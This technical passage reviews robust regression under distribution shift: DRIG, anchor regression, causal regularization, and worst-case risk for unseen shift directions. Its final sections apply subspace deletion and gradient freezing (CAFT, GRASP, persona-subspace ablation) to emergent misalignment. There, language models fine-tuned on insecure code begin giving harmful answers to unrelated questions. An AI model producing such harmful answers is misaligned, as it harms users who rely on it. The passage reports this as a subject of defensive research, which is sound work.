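The reference assumption fails if one hospital has noisier temperature readings and another has noisier blood-pressure readings, because neither is less disturbed in every direction. Shen and colleagues extend the guarantee to some cases without a reference. The data must include a group of mildly disturbed environments, each less disturbed in every direction than all the environments outside the group and than the weighted average. The guarantee also requires a condition on which of the mild environments has the lowest error at the fitted weights. These conditions held in 3,480 of 10,000 random problems with three environments and no reference.

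They also prove that, without a reference, DRIG's objective lies between two worst-case risks, each over a different set of shifts. If the mild environments are nearly the same, so are the two sets, and DRIG comes close to minimizing both risks.

### Setting more than one number

DRIG-A, the first of two extensions by Shen and colleagues, replaces γwₑ with a separate non-negative multiplier for each disturbed environment. It chooses the multipliers that bring the scaled combination of training moments as close as possible to the second moments in the test environment. Unlabelled test inputs are enough to match the entries that involve only features, and labelled examples, if available, help match those that involve the label.

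This can change the shape of the permitted shifts, but only by mixing patterns from training. The last example has one disturbed environment, so DRIG-A has one multiplier and does no better than DRIG. If the two features had been disturbed in separate environments, DRIG-A could have raised the multiplier for the second feature's environment and set the other multiplier to zero.

DRIG-A+ replaces the scalar γ with a matrix Γₓ, so that γΔ becomes ΓₓΔΓₓ, where Δ is the average training increase in the features' second moments. Setting Γₓ and the label's multiplier to the same constant c gives ordinary DRIG with γ = c². With enough unlabelled inputs, one can choose Γₓ to make the features' second moments match those of the test environment, as long as Δ has full rank and the test moments are no smaller than the reference moments. In the example, Γₓ = diag(0, 4) turns Δ = diag(2, 0.5) into the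 true shift, diag(0, 8), and the error falls to 0.60, the lowest possible value.

DRIG-A+ uses only one multiplier for the label, γ_y, which it estimates from labelled test examples, and one is not always enough. If only the features shift, the covariance between features and label should rise by ΓₓΔΓₓβ∗, but the method uses γ_yΓₓΔβ∗. The two agree only if Γₓβ∗ = γ_yβ∗, which held in the example because β∗ was zero. In general, DRIG-A+ does not recover the causal weights even when the training data identify them, and Shen and colleagues present it as a method for prediction only.

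If one knew that only the features shift, labels from the test environment would be unnecessary. Two training environments with a full-rank difference identify β∗ and the noise covariances, and the unlabelled test inputs supply M, so the formula for the robust predictor gives the best weights. Test labels matter when the label or a hidden cause may also shift, as with Zuo and Wang's matching disturbances, which look the same in the inputs but require different predictors.

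With enough labelled test examples, fitting least squares directly to them is the best linear method. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG-A+ has a lower expected error than this when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are few enough, under a condition on how noisy the products of features and label are. The theorem gives neither the number of labels below which this holds nor the size of the advantage.

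### Stating the expected shift

A forecaster may know something about the next environment without having any data from it. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, propose targeted anchor regression for this case. The user states the mean m and covariance matrix T that the anchor will have at test. Let r be the residual Y − βᵀX, k the slopes from regressing r on the anchor, Σ_A the anchor's covariance in training, and a the predictor's intercept. With all training means at zero, the method minimizes

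E[r²] + kᵀ(T − Σ_A)k + (kᵀm − a)².

The second term replaces the anchor's training variation with the stated variation. The third is the squared bias that remains after the intercept corrects for the expected mean shift. Under the linear model, the total equals the expected squared error in the stated environment. Its minimizer also has the lowest worst-case error over an ellipsoid of shifts centred on m, so the user can treat T as a margin of uncertainty around a forecast.

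A known mean shift and a change in covariance have different effects, because an intercept can cancel a known shift but not a random one. In the anchor regression example with a hidden cause, the causal weight is 1 and its error is always 5. If the next shift is known to be 3, the best predictor has a weight of 2 and an intercept of −3, with an error of 3. If that shift doesn't occur, the same predictor has an error of 12. Oberst and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, where the targeted method did better than anchor regression and least squares under the expected shift but worse on the training distribution.

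Because the matrix T describes the anchor rather than the features, it can represent shifts of any shape that act through the anchor, but it can't protect against shifts that the anchor doesn't cause. The anchor must also be measured well. If noise makes up half the variance of a single measured anchor, the setting that should cover shifts with up to five times the training second moment covers only those with up to three times. With only one measurement of the anchor, the user can't tell from the data how noisy it is, and so can't simply correct for the noise. Oberst and colleagues prove that two measurements with independent noise restore the full guarantee if both respond to every direction in which the anchor varies.

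The table compares what each method needs, for p features and q anchor variables.

| Method | Numbers to set | What sets them |
|---|---|---|
| DRIG | 1 | A judgement about the size of future shifts |
| DRIG-A | One per disturbed environment | Unlabelled test inputs; labels are optional |
| DRIG-A+ | p(p + 1)/2 + 1 | Many unlabelled test inputs and a few labelled ones |
| Targeted anchor regression | q means and q(q + 1)/2 variances and covariances | A forecast of the anchor at test |

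Oberst and colleagues tested their method on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities. They held out one season at a time in each city, used temperature as the anchor, and predicted pollution from other weather variables. With cross-validation, the selected anchor penalty was zero in 11 of the 20 cases. In the other nine, the mean squared error was 0.537 for least squares, 0.531 for anchor regression and 0.525 for the targeted method. The targeted method beat least squares in eight of those cases and was worse by 0.001 in the ninth. These gains are small, and the targeted method used the actual mean and variance of temperature in the held-out season. A real forecast would be less accurate, though seasonal temperatures are fairly predictable.

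### Gene activity and intensive care

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on data from human retinal cells in which experimenters had perturbed one gene at a time. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data had 11,485 unperturbed cells, which served as the reference, and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with one of these ten genes perturbed. The test environments had other genes perturbed, which were not among the predictor's inputs.

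The test used the 50 environments, out of several hundred, where least squares fitted to the reference data did worst. DRIG's largest error across them fell as γ rose and levelled off once γ passed about 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern with a higher largest error, and GroupDRO did worse than either. This suggests that the perturbations changed variances in ways that helped DRIG. Selecting environments this way favours any method that moves away from the reference fit, so the comparison with anchor regression is more informative than the one with least squares.

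For the adaptive methods, they pooled the 50 environments into one test distribution. With a fairly small labelled sample from that distribution, DRIG-A and DRIG-A+ both had lower errors than the methods that used only training data, and DRIG-A+ did best. Its advantage over least squares fitted to the labelled test sample shrank as the sample grew, as the theory predicts.

The second test used 31 measurements from intensive-care records to predict a patient's average heart rate 48 to 72 hours after admission. The training data were 784 patients from four regions of the United States, and the test data were 67 patients from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than ERM, while anchor regression and GroupDRO did not improve on ERM. No region satisfied the reference assumption, so the main guarantee doesn't apply. With 67 test patients, the estimated mean squared error has a standard error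 of around 17% even if the prediction errors are normally distributed, so the result is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

### Causal regularization without a reference

The causal regularization of Berarducci and colleagues adds a penalty to the average error in two environments. Let G_Δ and Z_Δ be the differences between the environments' values of E[XXᵀ] and E[XY], and let β̄ solve G_Δβ̄ = Z_Δ. The penalty is

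(β − β̄)ᵀ|G_Δ|(β − β̄),

where |G_Δ| is G_Δ with its negative eigenvalues made positive. At γ = 0 the method gives ERM with equally weighted environments, and as γ grows it approaches β̄.

Making the eigenvalues positive removes the need for a reference. Suppose one environment adds variance 3 to the first feature and the other adds variance 3 to the second. The difference is G_Δ = diag(3, −3), and a penalty based on it would reward errors caused by shifts in the second feature. With |G_Δ| = diag(3, 3), the method guards against shifts in both features. A drawback is that when G_Δ has eigenvalues of both signs, the shape of |G_Δ| can depend on the units in which the features are measured.

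If G_Δ is invertible, the limit β̄ is unique, and it is the point where a small change in the weights changes both environments' errors equally. Berarducci and colleagues prove that β̄ also equals the causal weights if the average label given its direct causes is the same linear function in every environment, and the average product of each feature with the residual from the causal prediction is also the same in every environment. If G_Δ is singular, there may be many solutions or none. If there are none, they propose adding nonlinear functions of the features until a solution exists.

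When the conditions fail, the limit can be far from the causal weights. In one simulation, the second environment shifted the label directly, and the label affected the second feature. The causal weights were 1 and 0, but the estimated limit was 0.44 and −0.92. In another simulation, each environment shifted a different feature and left the label's equation unchanged. The estimates then approached the causal weights, although neither environment was a reference. Anchor regression did not find the causal weights because two environments provided only one equation for two weights.

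The benefit was smaller in a physical test. The researchers used a light tunnel, an apparatus with known causal relations, where 5 of 17 variables directly affect an infrared sensor. Over the 857 pairs of environments for which cross-validation chose a positive γ, their method wrongly flagged an average of 3.8 of the 12 non-causes as causes, compared with 4.3 for ERM. Both methods found about 3.2 of the 5 true causes.

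Cross-validation here chooses the γ that minimizes the penalty on held-out data from the two training environments. With unlimited data, the penalty is always smallest at γ = ∞, so a finite choice reflects sampling error, not the likely size of future shifts. In the two simulations where the weights approach the causal weights as γ → ∞, cross-validation chose γ = 30, the largest candidate value.

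Berarducci and colleagues also used the retinal-cell data but evaluated all 417 remaining perturbations instead of the 50 hardest. With the full training data, cross-validation chose γ = 1.93, and ERM had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments, mostly by small margins. With only 100 cells per training environment, cross-validation chose γ = 0.28, and causal regularization had the lower error in about 77%, with large improvements in some of the worst cases. In an approximate check of the full-data guarantee, they found 121 test environments within the bound for γ = 0 and another 77 within the bound for γ = 1.93. The other 219, more than half, lay outside the shifts the method was designed to cover.

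## Test shifts in directions never seen in training

A new environment can lie outside the shifts a robust method covers because its shift is larger than expected, or because it moves the features in a direction that never varied in training. A larger γ would cover the first kind of shift, but no value of γ covers the second, because anchor regression and DRIG only enlarge shifts found in the training data. Kostin and colleagues work out what the training data still determine in the second case, and how well any predictor can do.

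### What the training data determine

They use the additive-shift model, X = A + η and Y = β∗ᵀX + ξ, and assume that one training environment has no shift. If the shift in another environment has second moment Mₑ, then E[XXᵀ] in that environment exceeds its value in the unshifted one by Mₑ, and E[XY] differs by Mₑβ∗, as in the two-environment calculation for DRIG.

The training data therefore determine the part of β∗ in the directions in which the features shifted (the known directions), but contain no information about the part in the perpendicular directions (the new directions). If α is any vector perpendicular to all the training shifts, we can replace β∗ with β∗ + α and Σηξ with Σηξ − Σηα, and adjust the variance of ξ, without changing the means, variances or covariances in any training environment.

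Whether this matters depends on the test shift. The expected error of weights β is

R₀(β) + (β∗ − β)ᵀE[AAᵀ](β∗ − β),

where R₀(β) is the error in the unshifted environment. If the test shift stays within the known directions, the second term involves only the known part of β∗. The robust risk and the robust predictor are then identifiable even though β∗ is not, as happens in anchor regression.

*Exploiting Independent Instruments* (2022) proves a similar result for nonlinear models. A predictor can be worst-case optimal under changes in an instrument's distribution even if the data don't identify the causal function. This guarantee holds only if the instrument stays within the range seen in training. The linear guarantee extends to larger shifts in the known directions only because it assumes effects remain linear beyond the training range.

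### Three models that fit the same data

A constructed example has two features, with β∗ = (0, 0), Ση = I, Σηξ = (0.6, 0) and label noise of variance 1. One training environment has no shift. In the others, the two features shift by equal amounts, so all the training shifts lie along (1, 1).

Least squares on the unshifted data gives weights of (0.6, 0) and an error of 0.64. Anchor regression with a very large γ gives weights of (0.3, −0.3). Equal shifts in the two features cancel under these weights, so the error is 0.82 for a shift of any size along (1, 1).

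Suppose that at test the features shift by equal amounts in opposite directions, each with variance m. The second moment of this shift has m on the diagonal and −m off it, which adds m(β₁ − β₂)² to the error, where β₁ and β₂ are the predictor's two weights. The weights differ by 0.6 in both least squares and anchor regression, so both errors rise by 0.36m. Anchor regression gives no protection against this shift, and it does worse than least squares for every m because it has given up accuracy to guard against a shift that didn't occur.

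These figures use the true β∗, which the user doesn't know. Any β∗ of the form (t, −t) fits the training data equally well. The table shows the error that the test shift adds for three values of t.

| True weights β∗ | Least squares or anchor regression | Ignoring both features |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.36m | 0 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0 | 0.36m |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | 1.44m | 0.36m |

Anchor regression's weights match the causal weights by luck in the second row and have the wrong signs in the third. More data from the same environments would not show which row is true.

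### The worst case over every model that fits

Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk as the largest robust risk over all the parameters that fit the training data. Without a further assumption, this is infinite for every predictor, because t could be any number. They therefore assume that β∗ has a length of at most C. If β_S is the known part of β∗, the unknown part has a length of at most

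K = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²).

They also split the shift matrix in two:

M = γM₀ + γ'UUᵀ.

M₀ covers only known directions. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the new directions in which a test shift is possible, and γ' is the strength of the shift there. The worst-case robust risk is then

R₀(β) + γ(β_S − β)ᵀM₀(β_S − β) + γ'(K + ‖Uᵀβ‖)².

The first two terms are the ordinary robust risk for shifts in known directions. In the third, Uᵀβ is the predictor's weight on the new directions. A shift in those directions causes an error proportional to the squared gap between the true weights, which are unknown, and the predictor's. The gap is largest, at K + ‖Uᵀβ‖, when the true weights have length K and point opposite to Uᵀβ. Once the user has chosen C, M₀, U and the two strengths, the training distributions determine the expression.

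### How the best achievable error grows

The main theorem of Kostin and colleagues describes the lowest worst-case robust risk that any linear predictor can reach. If γ' is zero, this minimum levels off as γ grows, because a predictor can match β_S in the known directions, which makes the second term zero. In the example, the minimum rises from 0.64 towards a limit of 0.82.

If γ' is positive, every predictor's risk includes at least γ'K², so the best achievable error grows without limit as γ' grows. When γ' is above some threshold, the best predictor gives the new directions no weight, and its error grows by exactly K² per unit of γ'. The error of a fixed predictor that uses these directions grows by (K + ‖Uᵀβ‖)² per unit. Below the threshold, the best predictor keeps some weight on the new directions because they still help on data that shift little. As γ' approaches zero, the best predictor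 approaches the anchor regression solution for the same γ.

The next table applies this to the example. We assume that β∗ has a length of at most 0.42, so the last two rows of the previous table are the extreme cases. We also allow shifts of any size along (1, 1). Both features shift with variance m, so γ' is 2m.

| m | Best weights | Best worst-case error | Anchor regression | Ignoring both features |
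|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.25 | (0.1, −0.1) | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 1.72 | 3.70 | 1.72 |

The weights reach zero at m = 0.5. The paper's formula gives a threshold of m = 1, which is sufficient here but higher than necessary. When the features' noises are correlated, the formula can also give a threshold that is too low. It includes only the new directions' covariance with the label's noise, but a predictor can also use a new direction to cancel noise in a known one.

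### What the bound on the coefficients assumes

The training data don't determine C, and the result depends on it. Doubling C in the example would make the weights reach zero at m = 0.25 instead of 0.5. The length of β∗ also depends on the units of the features. Measuring mass in kilograms instead of grams multiplies its coefficient by 1,000, so a single bound makes sense only if the features are on comparable scales.

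Giving a new direction no weight is best under large shifts only because the bound is symmetric around zero, so positive and negative coefficients are equally possible. If a user had good reason to think β∗ was close to (0.3, −0.3), keeping the anchor regression weights would be better than dropping them.

Some of the permitted models may also be implausible. In the third row of the first table, the model fits only if the label's noise has a variance of 1.54, although the label's total variance in the unshifted data is 1. The effects of the features and the noise would have to partly cancel. This can happen, but a user who knows the system may be able to rule it out and choose a smaller C.

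Other methods replace the bound with different assumptions. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) assumes a known causal diagram that also marks what can differ between environments, and looks for a classifier's worst possible performance consistent with the diagram and the training distributions. This can rule out models that a bound on length would allow, but it requires much more knowledge of the system, including the diagram, which Kostin and colleagues don't assume is known.

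Another option is to use information beyond means and covariances. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, assume that the label's noise is independent of the causal prediction. The causal predictor's mean squared error is then the same for high and low predicted values, so they penalize predictors whose error varies with the predicted value. With normally distributed data, least squares also avoids this penalty, because its residual is independent of the features. The penalty alone therefore can't identify the causal function, and they need a further condition.

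Yang and colleagues also combine their penalty with DRIG. On the retinal-cell data that Shen and colleagues used, the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. But the penalty does not replace data from an environment where the features shift in a new direction, because it guards against reweightings of the existing data, which leave the label's distribution given the features unchanged.

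### When protection increases reliance on an untested feature

In the example, anchor regression and least squares rely equally on the new direction. If the features' noises are correlated, anchor regression can rely on it more than least squares does. Suppose both features have noise variance 1, their noises have correlation 0.5, and each has covariance 0.6 with the label's noise. Again β∗ is zero. Only the first feature shifted in training.

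Least squares on unshifted data gives both features a weight of 0.4. Anchor regression with a very large γ drops the first feature to guard against shifts in it, and raises the weight on the second to 0.6 because the second is now the only source of the information they shared. If the second feature then shifts with variance m, the error rises by 0.16m for least squares and 0.36m for anchor regression.

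### Simulations and gene activity

Kostin and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 15 features. The training data had one unshifted environment and six with random mean shifts, which gave six known directions. When the test shifts stayed within these directions, the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off as γ grew, while least squares' error kept rising.

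The researchers then fixed γ at 40 and added shifts in two new directions, with γ' between 0 and 2. All the errors grew roughly linearly, but those of anchor regression and least squares grew much faster than that of the worst-case robust predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical minimum. This confirms the calculation but gives little evidence of how often the method would help in practice, because the researchers gave it the true γ' and chose the unknown part of β∗ to be as harmful as possible, which is the case the method is designed for.

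The second test used gene activity measurements from K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line, in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that were always active in the untreated cells and predicted each gene's activity from the three other genes most strongly related to it.

Each training set contained 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. There were 84 training sets, one for each choice of suppressed gene for each of the 28 targets. Cells in which one of the other two predictor genes was suppressed made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of each test set, and the rest were new cells of the same kind as in training. To vary the strength of the shift, the researchers selected between 10% and 90% of the treated cells, starting with those closest to the untreated average.

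Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when no test cells had an unseen suppression. Once a third of the cells had one, both methods did worse than least squares, and the worst-case robust predictor did best. Its advantage grew as that share increased. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier robust methods rose considerably.

This change in the ranking is good evidence that a robust method's success on familiar shifts doesn't carry over to new ones. It is weaker evidence for the worst-case robust predictor itself. The researchers used γ = 50 for anchor regression, DRIG and their own method, and a smaller γ might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't compare their method with ridge regression, which shrinks the weights without using environments, so some of the gain may come from smaller weights in general rather than from separating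 known directions from new ones.

### Justifying the assumed shift matrix

The best evidence for M is a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new environment. Kostin and colleagues suggest using that environment's E[XXᵀ] as M. This bound is valid but loose, because it includes the ordinary variation of η. Under the model, subtracting the unshifted environment's E[XXᵀ] from it leaves exactly E[AAᵀ]. In the two-feature example, this would reveal the new direction and the value of m, but the user would still need the bound C because β∗ in that direction would remain unknown.

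A few labelled examples from the test environment can help when the shift is in a direction never seen in training. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, 50 such examples were enough for DRIG-A+ to select a matrix of tuning parameters and improve on DRIG with a fixed γ.

Without data from the new environment, the user has to justify the shifts they allow by explaining what could cause them. A hospital that plans to replace its thermometers has a reason to allow a shift in temperature readings, even if they never shifted in training. M also has to include indirect effects, so if suppressing one gene changes the activity of two others, the new direction involves all three. The targeted method of Oberst and colleagues also lets the user add protection in chosen directions, but only against shifts that act through an anchor, which the user must observe directly or through proxies.

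A user with no such knowledge can allow large shifts in every new direction, but this can reduce accuracy. In the simulation with 15 features, the predictor could no longer use nine directions. In the two-feature example, the error rises from 0.82 to 1 if no new shift occurs. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that in a linear model, if shifts can be unlimited in every direction, the causal function is the only worst-case optimal predictor. It also proves that a predictor optimized for the wrong set of shifts can do worse than the causal function, so restricting M to improve accuracy is also risky.

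As a partial check, one can leave out each training environment in turn and measure how much of its shift lies outside the directions spanned by the others. If most of the shift lies outside, there is little reason to expect a new environment's shift to stay within the known directions. The typical size of the outside part also gives a rough value for γ'.

With finite data, this check requires deciding which directions count as known. Sampling noise makes every direction appear to vary a little, so Kostin and colleagues suggest either using the number of shift directions, if it is known in advance, or discarding small eigenvalues. A direction that barely varied is known in theory, but the estimate of β∗ along it may be too noisy to use, just as a small eigenvalue of F makes a spurious direction hard to find.

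Where experiments are possible, the most direct solution is to collect data from an environment in which the doubtful direction varies, which makes β∗ identifiable in that direction. Kostin and colleagues suggest using their risk to choose the experiment. For a given predictor, one can calculate which model that fits the data would cause the largest error, then test the shift that would reveal that error.

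## Removing, freezing or re-estimating a subspace

Anchor regression and DRIG need a bound on the shift, which always assumes something about the shift's shape. If a predictor gives a subspace no weight, the user doesn't have to bound shifts inside it. The user still has to choose the right subspace, but doesn't have to predict how its features will change. The simplest way to give a subspace no weight is to delete it. The user can instead freeze it, so that new training can't change how the model uses it, or re-estimate its weights on recent labelled data.

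### Why the shape of the shift stops mattering

Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Any shift inside it has the form A = Uz, where z is a random vector with one entry per direction. If a linear predictor has Uᵀβ = 0, the shift changes its output by

βᵀA = βᵀUz = 0.

This holds for every z, whether its entries share one strength, have separate variances or move together.

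In the additive-shift model, the shift may still change the label, by β∗ᵀUz. The error therefore stays constant only if the features in the subspace have no stable effect on the label. So giving unseen directions no weight, as Kostin and colleagues recommend for large shifts, limits the error but doesn't stop it from growing.

In the opening two-feature example, neither feature has a stable effect on the label, so deleting a subspace fully protects the predictor against shifts within it. The table shows the error of the best predictor after three different deletions. As before, the shifts have variance 4 in each feature, or variance 8 in the first feature if only that feature shifts.

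| Deleted subspace | Weights | No shift | They move oppositely | Both move together | Only feature 1 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, −1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 6.04 | 3.16 |
| Feature 1 | (0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0.64 |
| Both features | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Deleting the uninformative direction (1, −1) loses no predictive information and prevents opposed shifts of any size from affecting the predictions. ERM with unlimited data also gives this direction no weight, but with 100 training examples the fitted weight would have a standard error of about 0.05. An opposed shift with variance 400 in each feature would then add about 2.2 to the expected error.

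The same predictor has no protection when the features move together. Deleting both features protects against every shift but discards all their useful information. Choosing a subspace therefore means making an assumption about the shift, and the wrong subspace can do as much harm as the wrong shift matrix.

### Three treatments of one unstable direction

Suppose the features always move together, so the direction (1, 1) is unstable. Let s be the variance of the shift along the unit vector in that direction. The lowest possible error is 1 − 0.72/(1 + s), while deletion always gives an error of 1. Deletion's error is therefore 0.72 above the minimum when there is no shift, but only 0.08 above it when s is 8, as in the table. If s is known, shrinking the weight always gives a lower error than deleting it, but deletion doesn't require knowing s.

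Freezing and re-estimating are compromises. Suppose an earlier model, perhaps trained on much broader data, gave both features a weight of 0.2. Training on new data without shifts would raise both weights to 0.6.

| Treatment of the direction (1, 1) | Error, no shift | Error, both move together |
|---|---|---|
| Use the new weights (0.6, 0.6) | 0.28 | 6.04 |
| Delete (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Freeze at the old weights (0.2, 0.2) | 0.60 | 1.24 |
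| Re-estimate in each environment | 0.28 | 0.92 |

Freezing keeps some of the benefit of the unstable direction, but it leaves the model exposed to shifts in that direction and depends on the old model's weights being reasonable. Re-estimation gives the lowest error in both columns, assuming enough labelled data from each new environment. Deletion needs no information about the old model or the new environment.

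### Deleting a concept during fine-tuning

Researchers have applied deletion and freezing to emergent misalignment in language models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they presented the same code as teaching material, the effect largely disappeared. One explanation is that the original training data combine the task of writing vulnerable code with a spurious feature, the character of a malicious author.

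Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to prevent this kind of generalization. It acts on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find candidate directions by comparing the activations of the original model with those of a model already fine-tuned on the data.
2. Label the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
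3. Fine-tune the original model again while removing these directions from the activations at selected layers.

If U spans the chosen directions, the third step replaces each activation vector h with h − UUᵀh. Later layers then get no information from that subspace at that layer, so the model can't learn to use it. This guarantee is weaker than for a linear predictor because a network can represent the same concept in other directions or recompute it in a later layer.

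Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, list results for two versions of CAFT on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 4.0% misaligned answers to general questions. The share was 0.5% when CAFT found its directions with PCA, and 2.4% when it used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The share of vulnerable code on the training task fell from 93.9% to 84.8% and 87.3%. (Vulnerable code counts as success here because it is what the training data teach.)

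*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests deletion with a subspace chosen before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses, describing the speaker as dangerously reckless in one case and cautious in the other. Because the responses were the same, differences in the activations had to come from the descriptions. Nadaf used the main directions of these differences as the subspace.

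Deleting this subspace at three layers throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Deleting a random subspace of the same dimension lowered it only to 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the activations of a model without harmful fine-tuning raised the share from 0% to as much as 45.4%, further evidence that these directions affect misalignment.

The deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, with adherence falling from 0.902 to 0.000. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the deletion removed a spurious feature or the ability to give any bad advice. The two measures also overlap, because both come from a judge's rating of how aligned the answers are, so a model that gives good answers everywhere must score low on adherence.

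Timing also mattered. When Nadaf deleted the subspace from a model after harmful fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or deletion may work less well at that stage.

Other defences during training also have drawbacks. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared several that don't delete a subspace. Penalizing differences from the original model's outputs reduced misalignment but made it harder to learn an artificial arithmetic task that required new behaviour. Another method adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that fitting the data doesn't require the weights to shift in that direction. It worked well in ordinary fine-tuning but could prevent the model from learning during reinforcement learning. The best overall results came from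 mixing in ordinary training examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did.

### Freezing the largest part of an update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that deleting a concept removes too much, because the original model may use it legitimately. For instance, a model that writes about computer security needs some representation of attackers. Their method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), leaves the original representation in place and tries to stop fine-tuning from adding new reliance on it.

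GRASP works with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices and learns a small correction ΔW to each. A singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of pieces ordered by size. Each piece responds to one combination of inputs, v, and changes one combination of outputs, u. GRASP uses the largest piece:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and save the corrections.
2. For each weight matrix, find the vectors u and v of the largest piece of ΔW. Then discard the corrections.
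3. Fine-tune the original model again. At every step, replace the gradient g for each matrix with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

The last step removes the part of the gradient that would change uᵀWv, the strength of the connection from v to u. If the optimizer follows the gradient exactly, uᵀWv does not change. Common optimizers rescale the gradient, so it can still change slightly. In one experiment, the correction's component along uvᵀ averaged 0.718 of the correction's overall size after normal fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP.

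This is a narrower restriction than giving a subspace no weight. The original connection from v to u remains, and the second fine-tune can still learn new connections from v to other outputs or from other inputs to u. So the projection argument doesn't apply to GRASP, and a shift along v can still change the model's behaviour.

### When the largest part is the spurious one

GRASP needs no labels for the spurious feature and no division of the data into environments. Instead, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split each training example's gradient into a spurious part and a task part, and make three assumptions:

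1. The spurious part is αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ. The vectors u_S and v_S have length 1 and are the same for every example, and only the positive number αᵢ varies.
2. The task part is an average μ_T plus independent noise with mean zero. The average spreads roughly evenly over r_T directions, as it might if the data cover many kinds of security flaw.
3. The mean ᾱ of the αᵢ is much larger than the overall size of μ_T, and also much larger than the noise left after averaging over N examples.

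The first assumption is a scalar model of how strongly each example pushes the model being trained towards the spurious feature. It does not describe how that feature will shift at test time.

They treat ΔW as proportional to the sum of all the gradients. If u₁ and v₁ are the vectors of its largest piece, they prove that

|u₁ᵀu_S| · |v₁ᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ / (ᾱ√N)),

where τ bounds the size of the noise. The left side is 1 if GRASP finds the spurious directions exactly. As an illustration, let N be large enough to ignore the last term, and let ᾱ equal ‖μ_T‖. If the task covers 100 directions, the bound is 0.8. With 25 directions it is 0.6, and with four it is 0, which guarantees nothing. If ᾱ is five times ‖μ_T‖, as the third assumption intends, 25 directions are enough for a bound of 0.92.

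More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. If the task itself has a strong common direction, more examples of the same kind will not separate that direction from the spurious feature.

A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the projection removes nearly all of the spurious gradient and at most a fraction of order 1/√r_T of the average task gradient. Both theorems simplify how networks learn, since real fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way.

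### Spurious features with several directions

A spurious feature may need more than one direction. For example, an author's character could affect both tone and content. In the extended version of GRASP, the spurious part of each gradient is αᵢA_S, where A_S is a fixed matrix of rank k. The method uses the k largest pieces of ΔW instead of only the largest.

This is still a scalar model, because all k directions grow and shrink together with αᵢ, but finding the subspace doesn't really depend on that restriction. If each direction had its own strength in each example, the average gradient would still contain every direction whose average strength was not zero. But a direction whose strength was positive as often as negative would largely cancel in the average, and GRASP would miss it, much as anchor regression misses changes in variance.

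The weakest spurious direction limits the accuracy. Let s_k be its strength relative to the strongest, and let

ε = ‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱs_k√r_T),

ignoring the noise. If ε is below 1, the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ᾱ twice ‖μ_T‖, 25 task directions and equally strong spurious directions, ε is 0.1 and the angle is at most about 6 degrees. If the weakest direction is only a quarter as strong, ε is 0.4 and the angle could be as large as 42 degrees. The smallest eigenvalue of Zhou and colleagues' environment-difference matrix plays a similar role.

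To choose k, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest looking for a large drop between successive singular values that recurs across weight matrices and random splits of the data. If there is no clear drop, the theorem shouldn't be used. Their experiments all use k = 1, so the extended version is untested.

### Insecure code, medical advice and political drift

The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code. A judge model then rated 100 answers to each of eight general questions. Besides CAFT, the comparison includes v-ref, which freezes directions as GRASP does but finds them from activations that a judge labelled as aligned or misaligned. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

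| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
| v-ref, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| v-ref, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

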